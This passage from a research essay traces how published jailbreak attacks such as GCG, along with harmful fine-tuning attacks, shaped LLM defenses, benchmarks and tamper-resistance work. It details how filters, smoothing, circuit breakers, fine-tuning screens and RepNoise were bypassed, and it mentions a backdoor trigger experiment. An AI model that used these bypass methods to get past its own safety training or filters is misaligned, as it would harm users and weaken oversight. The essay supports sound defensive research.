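Jain and colleagues used a plain cutoff and a stricter version that checks the prompt in short windows. On average, these also flagged about 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts, which they considered too many for a filter that simply rejects what it flags. They then attacked their own filters, which the creators of image defenses had often done badly. When they altered GCG to favor probable text, the new suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the stricter one. The attack stopped working when they pushed the search further toward ordinary-looking text. In image research, by contrast, attackers had usually found it easy to fool a detector and a classifier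 together. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to weak methods for searching over text and warned that these might improve.

Zou and colleagues (2024) cite AutoDAN, an October 2023 attack that writes stealthier prompts, as evidence that perplexity filters work only against attackers who don't account for them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy". So much of the filters' influence was on the people designing attacks, who learned to produce more fluent text.

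Paraphrasing removes the suffix instead of detecting it. On Vicuna, this cut GCG's success rate to 5%, the same as with no attack. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10% to 15%. An attacker with access to the paraphrasing model can make it repeat the suffix unchanged, as Jain and colleagues showed with one example.

### Why adversarial training was slow to carry over

Adversarial training had been the most durable defense for image models, so it was an obvious candidate for language models, but it needs a constant supply of new attacks. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack. Generating a single suffix could take hours, even on several processors, so they trained a model on human-written attack prompts instead. GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

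Another team later trained a model called R2D2 on GCG's output. In Zou and colleagues' tests for their 2024 paper, GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 7.8% of the time. But PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 69.5% against an ordinary chat model of the same family. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, and Zou and colleagues were promoting a rival defense. Still, R2D2 seems to have learned to resist GCG and little else. Networks trained against the fast image attack had shown the same weakness. R2D2 also scored worse than the ordinary model on a test of conversation (6.00 against 7.60 out of 10).

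### Deleting and scrambling the suffix

Erase-and-check comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defender deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. One of these 21 versions must be the original request. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the attack fails whatever the suffix contains. The method therefore catches at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches when nobody is attacking.

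The guarantee holds only up to the chosen length and does not cover an attacker who rewords the request so that the filter misses it. Kumar and colleagues also cover attackers who scatter tokens throughout the prompt, but the defender must then check far more versions. They offer three variants that need less compute but lack the guarantee, and they tested these against GCG.

Robey and colleagues built SmoothLLM on the observation that changing a few characters in a GCG suffix usually stops it from working. SmoothLLM makes this protection more dependable by taking a majority vote across several altered copies of the prompt. In a hypothetical case where each copy independently has an 80% chance of disabling the suffix, a majority of five will disable it about 94% of the time. The vote helps only when each copy has a better than even chance. Below that, adding copies makes the defense worse.

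Running up to 20 copies is expensive for a chatbot company, although it takes far fewer queries than the attack, which by default uses about 256,000 to produce one suffix. The scrambled text also makes the model less accurate. With light scrambling and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, whose prompts are readable sentences, on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues, who created the defense, designed an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger than the original, but image research gives good reason to wait for an independent test. In February 2024, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* kept the idea of combining several altered copies but used changes that preserve the meaning, and reported a better balance between safety and ordinary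 performance.

All four defenses from 2023 work on the prompt before the model answers it. A company can apply them to every prompt it receives, but someone running an open-weight model can leave them out. Jain and colleagues add that anyone with the weights could fine-tune the safety training away without needing a suffix. The early defenses against GCG were therefore suited to closed models, even though the attack depended on open ones.

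### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues changed the model itself in their 2024 defense. They trained it on two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. On harmful text, training pushes the model's activations away from what they were in the original model. On the rest, it keeps them as they were. The quantity that training minimizes is:

$$L=c_s\max\big(0,\cos(r(x_s),r'(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert r(x_r)-r'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

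- $x_s$ is a piece of harmful text and $x_r$ is a piece of text on which the model should behave as before.
- $r$ gives the activations of the original model, and $r'$ those of the model in training.
- $\cos$ is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum means that training stops pushing once they are at right angles.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the distance between two sets of activations.
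- $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two equal.

The circuit-breaker paper names GCG, but its formula contains no GCG suffixes, and its central idea could have existed without the attack. That idea grew out of earlier research on reading and controlling activations, some of it by the same people. Published attacks mattered later, when the team chose the method's settings using stored attack prompts from the benchmark HarmBench and then tested the finished models on GCG and eight other attacks.

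Within about a month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the defended models. The attack alters the numbers that the model converts its input text into, which requires white-box access. Zou and colleagues had tested the same kind of attack on Llama 3 and reported a 9.6% success rate. A few simple changes to the attack accounted for the difference, much as a slightly modified attack had defeated defensive distillation in 2016. The result doesn't contradict the low figures for GCG, and a user of a closed chatbot could not carry out the attack. But a company releasing the weights of a model with circuit breakers would have to expect it.

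### The citation record

The GCG paper attracted attention quickly. Zou, Wang and colleagues looked back on it in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published on the website of Gray Swan AI, a security company that three of them have worked for or advised. They report more than 400 citations in less than a year and a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaks and defenses. The citation count is best read as a rough figure because they don't name the index they used, and indexes differ in which preprints, theses and workshop papers they include.

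Nor does it distinguish a defense paper from another attack, or either from a passing mention. The six defense papers discussed here show how much the use of GCG varies even among papers that take it seriously:

- **As raw material.** Alon and Kamfonas ran the code to produce examples for training their classifier.
- **As a tool for attacking their own defenses.** Jain and colleagues and Robey and colleagues both adapted GCG for this.
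- **As a test.** Kumar and colleagues, the semantic smoothing paper and the circuit-breaker paper mainly used it to measure how well their methods worked.

All six papers do more than mention GCG in passing, but this section includes them because they respond to it, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the first 400 citing papers did. About half of the citations that Jurgens and colleagues labeled by hand only gave background. If the same were true of GCG, about 200 of its first 400 citations would show little more than awareness of the paper. The share may well be lower for GCG, because it came with public code and a ready-made test set.

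### What changed at the companies

Zou and colleagues expected the companies to block the GCG suffixes they had published, and predicted on their website that some of the exact strings would stop working "after some time". On the day of publication, the software developer Simon Willison tried one of the strings on ChatGPT and reported in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that it worked as described. By November, Alon and Kamfonas had inferred, without testing it, that the best-known example was "likely blocked broadly", which they credited to the advance warning given to the companies.

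Because anyone with the code can produce new strings, blocking the old ones is at best a temporary fix. After a lasting change, the model would also resist suffixes that the company has never seen. The low rate for Claude 2 can't be an example of such a change, since the team measured it before the paper came out.

Llama 3 is a better test. Meta learned of GCG before it was published and released Llama 3 in April 2024, about nine months after publication. When Zou and colleagues ran GCG directly on the 8-billion-parameter version, the attack succeeded on 44.5% of requests. Robey and colleagues had measured 51% on Llama 2, but the two teams used different sets of requests, so the small drop may mean nothing. Either way, Llama 3 was still vulnerable after nine months' notice. Meta may have decided that defending against GCG was not worth much effort, since anyone could remove the model's safety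 training.

Closed models are harder to check in this way, because outsiders can't run GCG on them directly. In a retrospective written about a year after the attack, Zou and colleagues still described GCG and its improved versions as the state of the art in fully automated jailbreaking. They have an interest in saying so, but the description would have been hard to maintain if the main companies had fixed the underlying weakness.

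### Would it have happened anyway?

In their slides, Wang and colleagues credit GCG's central approximation to HotFlip, from 2017, and AutoPrompt, from 2020, two methods for finding text that changes a language model's output. Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. When they ran AutoPrompt with the rest of their setup, it found a suffix that worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, the same rate as GCG. On the more resistant Llama 2, AutoPrompt reached 35% and GCG 84%. A three-year-old method would therefore have been enough to break at least one popular chat model, given the right goal. That is hard to reconcile with the retrospective's description of GCG as the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method".

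Other researchers were already trying to automate such attacks. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had published *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. According to the GCG paper, they could not reliably attack text-only models by automatic search, but they succeeded against models that also accept images. Carlini and Nasr then joined the GCG team. At the University of Maryland, six of the people who later wrote the baseline-defenses paper had built PEZ, another method of searching for text, and had used it to get around the safeguards of the image generator Midjourney. By November 2023, Lapid and colleagues had a suffix attack that needed no gradients. If they would have developed it without GCG's example, keeping GCG secret would have delayed public knowledge of such suffixes by three or four months at most. But they may have been following GCG's lead.

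One objection is that AutoPrompt had been public for three years and nobody had used it this way. Zou and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers were mostly trying to fool text classifiers, where a string of gibberish proves nothing because it no longer has a correct label. Using gibberish to extract a harmful answer made sense only once capable chat models appeared. On this account, the obstacle was largely the lack of a worthwhile target, and companies removed it for everyone when they released ChatGPT and open chat models. That makes rediscovery more likely, though the failed attempts in June show that success was not guaranteed even then.

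The case that publication mattered rests on how defenders responded. Within ten weeks, four teams that shared no authors with the GCG paper had posted defenses against it. They used its suffixes or its test requests, and Alon and Kamfonas relied on its code, which they treated as a black box. Alon and Kamfonas wrote that releasing the code "could accelerate the search for solutions", and it did for their own paper. If the attack had been disclosed only privately to four companies, none of this public work would have followed.

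However, the speed of the response is weaker evidence of the attack's influence than it looks. The teams could move fast because they already had most of the methods. Detection, preprocessing and random smoothing all came from image research, and Jain and colleagues said they were testing existing types of defense rather than inventing new ones. A different attack a few months later could have prompted the same teams to start work, and some of the work might have begun before July. A list of papers chosen because they name GCG can't show how many defenses there would have been without it.

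The content of the early defenses is better evidence of GCG's influence than their dates. Alon and Kamfonas looked for long strings of improbable text, and Robey and colleagues relied on the fact that GCG suffixes stop working when a few characters change. Most other jailbreaks lack these features. If the first widely known automatic attack had been PAIR, which appeared in October 2023 and writes readable prompts, researchers would probably have had little reason to begin with a gibberish detector. Publication very probably changed which defenses researchers built first, and it probably brought some of them forward by a few months. But because these defenses relied on peculiarities of GCG, they were less useful once attackers moved to other methods.

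## Benchmarks built from published attacks

Published attacks also reach defenders through the tests that researchers share. Other teams immediately adopted AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. However, sharing a list of requests did not make results comparable. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 84% in the original paper, 51% in the SmoothLLM paper, and 31.8% and 3% in two benchmarks published in 2024. Much of this spread probably comes from how each team ran the test and what it counted as compliance.

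### From AdvBench to three larger tests

AdvBench had obvious flaws. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 machine-written requests asked for bomb-making instructions, so a defense that learned to recognize that one subject would gain almost five percentage points. Three research groups released replacements within nine months of the GCG paper: StrongREJECT, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). HarmBench had the largest set of harmful requests, and JailbreakBench was modeled on the RobustBench leaderboard for images.

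| Benchmark | Released | Harmful requests | Published attacks in its first tests | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | July 2023 | About 500, plus 500 harmful strings | GCG and three older search methods | A ready-made set of requests |
| HarmBench | February 2024 | 510 | 18 methods from 12 papers, including GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR and AutoDAN | One procedure for many attacks and models |
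| StrongREJECT | February 2024 | 313, about 10% from AdvBench | 37 methods, including PAIR and two versions of GCG | A score for how useful the answer is |
| JailbreakBench | April 2024 | 100, of which 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related contest | GCG, PAIR, a random-search attack and a popular handwritten jailbreak | A public archive of the attack prompts themselves |

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers. Changing only how much text the model could write before scoring shifted an attack's success rate by up to 30%. They then ran their 18 methods against 33 models under the same conditions. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked on all 33. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, but robustness differed a good deal between families, which suggests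 that training matters more than size.

R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, also came from the HarmBench team. Because a single GCG prompt took 20 minutes to produce, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and updated a few at each training step instead of starting again. Training took 16 hours on eight processors and cut GCG's success rate to 5.9% in the team's own tests. Two of the HarmBench researchers, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, had also worked on GCG, so some of the attack's creators were building on their own work.

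Souly and colleagues were more concerned about what counts as success. They tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many earlier tests would have counted these answers as successes because the model had not refused. StrongREJECT scores each answer as:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

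Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two values run from 0 to 1. A compliant answer that is fully convincing but only half specific scores 0.75, and a compliant answer with no content scores 0. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with the judgments of five paid labelers on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching the answer for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48, while HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT both came within about 0.01 of the labelers' scores on average. The high success rates in early jailbreak papers, including those that made defenses look urgent, therefore deserve some suspicion.

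Chao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the original GCG paper's scoring rule, which looks for particular strings in the answer. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 56% of 300 examples, compared with 90.7% for a language model judge. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, to expose defenses that simply refuse more requests.

Within two months of JailbreakBench's release, Chao and colleagues could list several papers that used its requests, including Google's report on Gemini 1.5. A major developer was therefore using a benchmark that draws partly on AdvBench, although this doesn't show that Google changed its model because of the results. The team that found the refusal direction was also an early user, so shared tests help people who develop attacks as well.

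### An audit of 932 papers

The broadest count of published attacks is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, May 2026), by four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read 932 papers from a database maintained by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models. Gemini listed the specific attacks each paper discussed and recorded whether the paper presented each one as new. The researchers left out attacks on training, including fine-tuning attacks. Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 of the papers, and merging different names for the same attack reduced these to 2,521 distinct attacks.

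GCG was the most frequently mentioned attack. It appeared in 376 papers, or 40% of the collection, under 29 names, so a search for "GCG" alone would miss some of them. AutoDAN appeared in 259 papers under 11 names. The total of 2,521 is imprecise because it includes 67 entries that the researchers filed under GCG, many of them presumably variants, and 161 that they later dropped as out of scope or not attacks.

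Iyer and colleagues checked the automated work in several ways. Human experts judged 92% of 200 sampled classifications correct. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks chose the same broad category 86.1% of the time. A different language model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini's broad category for 80.5% of the 200 sampled classifications. In 13 papers that an expert read closely, all 76 attacks Gemini extracted were real, but it missed nine lesser-known ones. The classifications are therefore good enough for comparing large categories but less reliable for measuring small differences between them.

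The choice of papers is a bigger problem than the classification. Promptfoo's database is about attacks and vulnerabilities, and the company has not published its criteria for including a paper. Iyer and colleagues tested its coverage against the reference list of an independent survey and found that the database contained only eight of the 26 attack papers that belonged in it. The techniques in the other 18 still appeared in the audit because papers in the database cited them, so the list of attack types may be fairly complete even though the counts are not. Since the database largely leaves out papers on defenses, the figure of 376 shows how central GCG became to attack research but not how many defenders responded to it.

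### What the benchmarks leave out

Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks into a matrix of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's goals: harmful text, control of the model's tools, private information or a disrupted service. The six columns are the kinds of defense the attack bypasses. The researchers then placed three main benchmarks in the matrix: HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The last two test whether models that use tools obey instructions hidden in outside data. The three benchmarks cover at most six cells (25%), and two of those cells only partly. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT covers no further cells.

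The 25% figure weights every cell equally. The covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types in the taxonomy, because researchers have concentrated on the same areas as the benchmarks. The sorting is also inconsistent in places. Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but their table places InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. The taxonomy lists no attacks in one of those cells, although both benchmarks test for attacks of that kind.

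Iyer and colleagues found that none of the six benchmarks tests attacks on model internals, such as steering. They classify GCG, which also needs white-box access, as an attack on input filters because it produces text. A developer could do well on all six benchmarks without learning whether the model withstands someone who alters its activations. One steering attack cited in the audit cut a small Vicuna model's refusals of AdvBench requests from 82% to 2%. Researchers can run such attacks on existing lists of requests, as this one did, but the six benchmarks don't include the attacks as standard tests. The gap is narrower than the audit suggests, because the six did not include TamperBench, which covers attacks on activations and weights.

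### One paper or a general rush?

Iyer and colleagues also calculated a novelty rate, the share of attack mentions in which a paper presents the attack as its own. They describe it as peaking at 26.9% in the second half of 2023, the period that began with GCG's publication, and then settling near 18%. The half-yearly figures are less tidy:

| Period | Papers with attacks | Novelty rate | New attacks per paper |
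|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| Second half of 2023 | 42 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| First half of 2024 | 74 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Second half of 2024 | 120 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 183 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Second half of 2025 | 182 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| 2026, to April 10 | 259 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The highest rate comes before GCG, but it is based on only three papers and means very little. After 2023 the rate fell to 14.7%, and it has risen in every period since. Part of the early fall is due to older attacks accumulating as the field grows, which reduces new attacks' share of the mentions even if researchers are as inventive as before. The number of attacks presented as new per paper, shown in the last column, changes much less after 2023.

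Most later attacks do not resemble GCG, which suggests that it did not open the field by itself. Only 67 of the 2,521 entries fall under GCG, and the taxonomy has more categories for attacks in which one language model writes prompts against another (36) than for gradient-based methods (26). This variety looks more like the result of a general rush after ChatGPT, with researchers trying whatever they could think of on a new and popular target.

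GCG could still have drawn researchers to the field even if they didn't copy its method. Five later attack papers that Mazeika and colleagues examined, including the one that introduced PAIR, compared their attacks with GCG. Beating a well-known attack is a convenient way to justify a new one, and AdvBench supplied requests for the comparison. On this evidence, GCG gave attack researchers a common reference point and may well have sped up their work. But the data start after ChatGPT's release and include only three papers from before GCG, so the timing of the papers can't separate GCG's effect from that of ChatGPT's release.

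### Keeping the tests current

A benchmark starts to go out of date as soon as its list of attacks is fixed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, February 2026) tried to reduce the delay in adding new attacks by bringing 30 published ones into one test setup. Under each paper's own conditions, the attacks' success rates differed from the reported ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with overshoots and undershoots nearly canceling out. The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge and the same requests. They took the requests from AdvBench, which was still in use two years after Souly and colleagues had described its flaws.

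The results show that testing a model against a single attack can be misleading. On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and one worked 94% of the time. None of the 30 attacks is white-box, so this comparison doesn't fill the gap the audit found. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that making known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale "may lower the barrier for misuse", and call for responsible release practices.

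### A benchmark with graded release

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks, took a more guarded approach in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with published jailbreak techniques. Its main measure is the "resilience gap", the fall in the share of acceptable answers. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under the rewritten requests, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

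These figures are rough. On answers that humans had labeled, the automated evaluator missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate, the benchmark would report at least 37.9% unsafe output even for a perfectly safe model, but it reports less than half that. The evaluator's error rate must have been different on the benchmark's own answers, and the published figures don't show what it was. Three of the larger models also appeared safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those models recognized the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave answers that the evaluator misjudged.

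The release rules are the more original part. Maple and colleagues treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the most likely one. They ended up with three levels of access:

| Access | Material |
|---|---|
| Public, for each model | Overall grade and resilience gap |
| Public, but only as averages across models | Results by type of harm and by category of attack |
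| Authorized auditors and trusted researchers | The specific attacks, prompts and code, the evaluator's settings, and each model's detailed results |

The methods, scoring rules and evaluator error rates are also public, and developers received 14 days' notice before publication. MLCommons has not yet published each model's results on child sexual exploitation, but it expects to do so once it can attach margins of error. Child-safety experts advised that these results would help organizations working against such exploitation. The benchmark is only partly secret because the 264 original requests come from a public practice set. It also excludes attacks on weights and activations, although anyone can carry these out on all eight models tested.

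### When defenders train on the test

Chao et al. and Maple et al. disagree about letting developers train models on attack prompts. Chao et al. published their prompts partly to allow this. They added that most attack code was already public and that search engines would supply most of the information the prompts elicit. Maple et al. withhold their prompts partly because training on them would raise scores without making models more robust. Who is right depends on whether a model trained on known prompts also resists new ones.

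The evidence so far suggests that defending against published attacks protects models from new ones only to a limited extent. Every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried on R2D2 did worse than against a comparable model, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and they suggested that developers may have trained the newer models against such suffixes. If so, publication did change released models, but the old suffixes may also transfer poorly to newer models. GCG still succeeded on 44.5% of requests when Zou and colleagues ran its search directly on a smaller Llama 3 model. The models differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results are consistent with developers blocking the published suffixes without fixing the underlying weakness.

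Old attacks can make a defense look better than it is, even when nobody has trained on them. In JailbreakBench's first results, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 80% to 3%, but a well-known handwritten jailbreak still worked 90% of the time. On Llama 2, the filter only reduced the random-search attack's success from 90% to 73%. A team that tested only against GCG would have concluded that the filter was excellent. However, nobody could have compared these results without a common test.

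Even these results overstate how well the defenses work, because Chao and colleagues reused prompts that each attack had found on the undefended model. They call this "possibly the simplest type of evaluation" and recommend adaptive attacks instead. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, is stricter because it searches for new altered images on every network it tests. HarmBench similarly runs GCG afresh on each open model. Defenders need working attack code to repeat such a search, whereas a list of old prompts is mainly useful for checking whether known vulnerabilities are fixed. For defense research, there is therefore a better case for publishing an attack's method and code than for publishing the prompts it has already found, although attackers also need the code to find new prompts.

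## Fine-tuning attacks and the search for tamper resistance

Most of the benchmarks described above test attacks made through the prompt. Fine-tuning attacks change the model itself, and in autumn 2023 several teams showed that these attacks need little further training. The defense research that followed is easier to trace to particular papers than the work that followed GCG.

### Five papers in five weeks

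Between October 4 and November 9, 2023, five teams posted papers showing that further training can make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They trained each model on a few harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 new harmful requests, based on the companies' lists of prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the most harmful grade.

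| Further training on | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The results for harmless data mean that a company adapting a model for, say, tutoring could weaken its safety training without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less cautious.

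They released less than the GCG team had. They told OpenAI about the results before publication, and they planned to publish their code but not all the data needed to jailbreak a model. They argued that releasing the code would make little difference, since ordinary fine-tuning was enough to jailbreak one. Withholding the finding would also have made little difference, because another team had posted a similar one the day before, according to the dates in Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*.

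### Controls on fine-tuning services

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. It already screened customers' training data at the time, according to release notes that Qi and colleagues cite, so this control came before the October papers. The screening did not stop the attacks. It flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples, although GPT-4, which Qi and colleagues used as a judge, gave them all the worst grade. OpenAI therefore had a model that could recognize the examples, and may have set its filter cautiously to avoid rejecting legitimate data. But neither the screening nor GPT-4 flagged a second set of ten examples, which had no openly harmful content. Training on that set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to as much as 87.3%.

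It is less clear what the companies changed afterward. Qi and colleagues expected that OpenAI might add protections in response to their disclosure. Huang and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google adopted filters after the first attacks and that the filters made those attacks less effective, but they give no date. Since OpenAI already had a filter, it may have tightened the existing one. Later attacks offer some indirect evidence that it did. In June 2024, a team published an attack on OpenAI's service designed to hide harmful training data from its checks, and others followed in 2025. Attackers would have had less reason to disguise their data if the filters had still missed it.

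Filters also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested one published moderation model and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Those error rates would be good enough for many purposes, but ten examples can undo a model's safety training, so missing even a small share of harmful ones matters.

A company that runs the fine-tuning can also add its own safety examples to whatever the customer uploads. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. The company can also test the finished model before making it available, but tests can miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and 63.3% of requests that included a secret trigger. None of these controls applies to an open-weight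 model.

### Counting the response

Huang and colleagues' survey allows a rough count of the research that followed. The survey covers publicly available papers, including preprints, that focus on attacks, defenses or explanations of harmful fine-tuning. They started from a set of early papers, used Google Scholar to find later work that cited them, and checked reference lists for missed papers. They finished the initial search in September 2024 and have since added newer papers. Their table lists only a selection of defenses.

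They also keep a longer list online. Ecosyste.ms' late-2025 copy, *awesome_LLM-harmful-fine-tuning-papers*, gives dates but few titles and seems to contain duplicates, so counts based on it are approximate.

| Year | Attacks in survey | Defenses in survey | Attacks in online list | Defenses in online list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 2024 | 8 | 28 | 8 | 38 |
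| 2025 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 64 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1 | Not covered | Not covered |

Both sources show defenses increasing from three in 2023 to dozens in 2024. The survey shows a sharp drop after 2024, but this is probably because of which papers it included, since the longer list shows defenses still increasing. Some of this work also passed peer review. According to Ecosyste.ms, the list's maintainers counted 7 papers on the subject at NeurIPS 2024 and 12 at ICLR 2025. One attack dated February 2024 in the survey is probably from 2025, because it improves on a method from June 2024.

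The jump fits the claim that the October papers created a new line of defense research, but the search method is biased toward that conclusion. Most of the attack papers from that autumn were among the starting points, so the search was bound to find papers that cite them. The field is also fairly concentrated. Tiansheng Huang, the survey's first author, co-wrote at least 6 of the 38 defenses in the survey.

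The papers' contents are better evidence. A defense called Security Vectors appeared on November 2, 2023, four weeks after Qi and colleagues' paper, and its creators tested it against one of that paper's attacks. At least three later defenses used the paper's set of harmful requests. These researchers were working on the problem as the attack papers had posed it.

Even so, some researchers were already working on the problem. Two of the survey's three defenses from 2023 appeared before October, including the work that supplied the safety examples Qi and colleagues mixed into their training data. Peter Henderson and colleagues had also proposed making models resist harmful fine-tuning and tested the idea on smaller models. Henderson then co-wrote the October paper, which cites the proposal. The attacks showed that popular chat models had this weakness and gave other researchers a reason to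 work on it.

Most of the resulting defenses can't protect open-weight models. Of the 38 in Huang and colleagues' table, 26 are applied during or after the customer's fine-tuning, so they work only if a company controls that process. The other 12 change the model beforehand, in a way that could survive its release.

### Building resistance into the weights

A tamper-resistant model is one whose safety behavior is hard to remove, even for someone who can alter the weights. Two methods from 2024 became the main test cases. Domenic Rosati and colleagues posted representation noising (RepNoise) in May, and Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues posted TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in August, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Andy Zou, who had led the work on GCG and circuit breakers, co-authored the TAR paper.

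RepNoise tries to erase harmful information. Its training pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise, so that an attacker has less to recover. In Huang and colleagues' notation, the developer looks for weights $w$ that solve:

$$\min_w\; f(w)-\lambda h(w)+\mu g(w)$$

TAR instead prepares the model for an attack by simulating one during training. Huang and colleagues simplify its objective to:

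$$\min_w\; \tilde f(w)-\lambda\, h\big(w-\alpha\nabla h(w)\big)$$

- $f(w)$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. It is low when the model refuses properly.
- $\tilde f(w)$ is a loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful.
- $h(w)$ is the loss on harmful text. The minus sign means that training tries to make it high.
- $g(w)$ measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise.
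- $w-\alpha\nabla h(w)$ gives the weights after one step of a simulated fine-tuning attack, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The full method simulates several steps.
- $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between the terms.

TAR resembles adversarial training for image classifiers and carries the same risk that the model will resist only the attacks used in training. Huang and colleagues note that TAR's basic idea is similar to Henderson's earlier proposal, so the idea probably did not come from the attacks of October 2023.

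Rosati and colleagues found that a model with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used TAR to remove knowledge about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 training steps, though the abstract of the ICLR 2025 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* mentions only "hundreds of steps".

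### The durability study

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the defended models that the two teams had released. Nicholas Carlini was a co-author, and Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 attack paper. The retests mostly used the kinds of attack that each defense was supposed to withstand.

Random variation alone could undo much of RepNoise's reported resistance. Rosati and colleagues had tested it by feeding the model its training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues let the order vary and ran the attack five times, the original figures fell within the range of their results. But in two of the three settings, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one, so an attacker could defeat RepNoise by trying a few more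 times.

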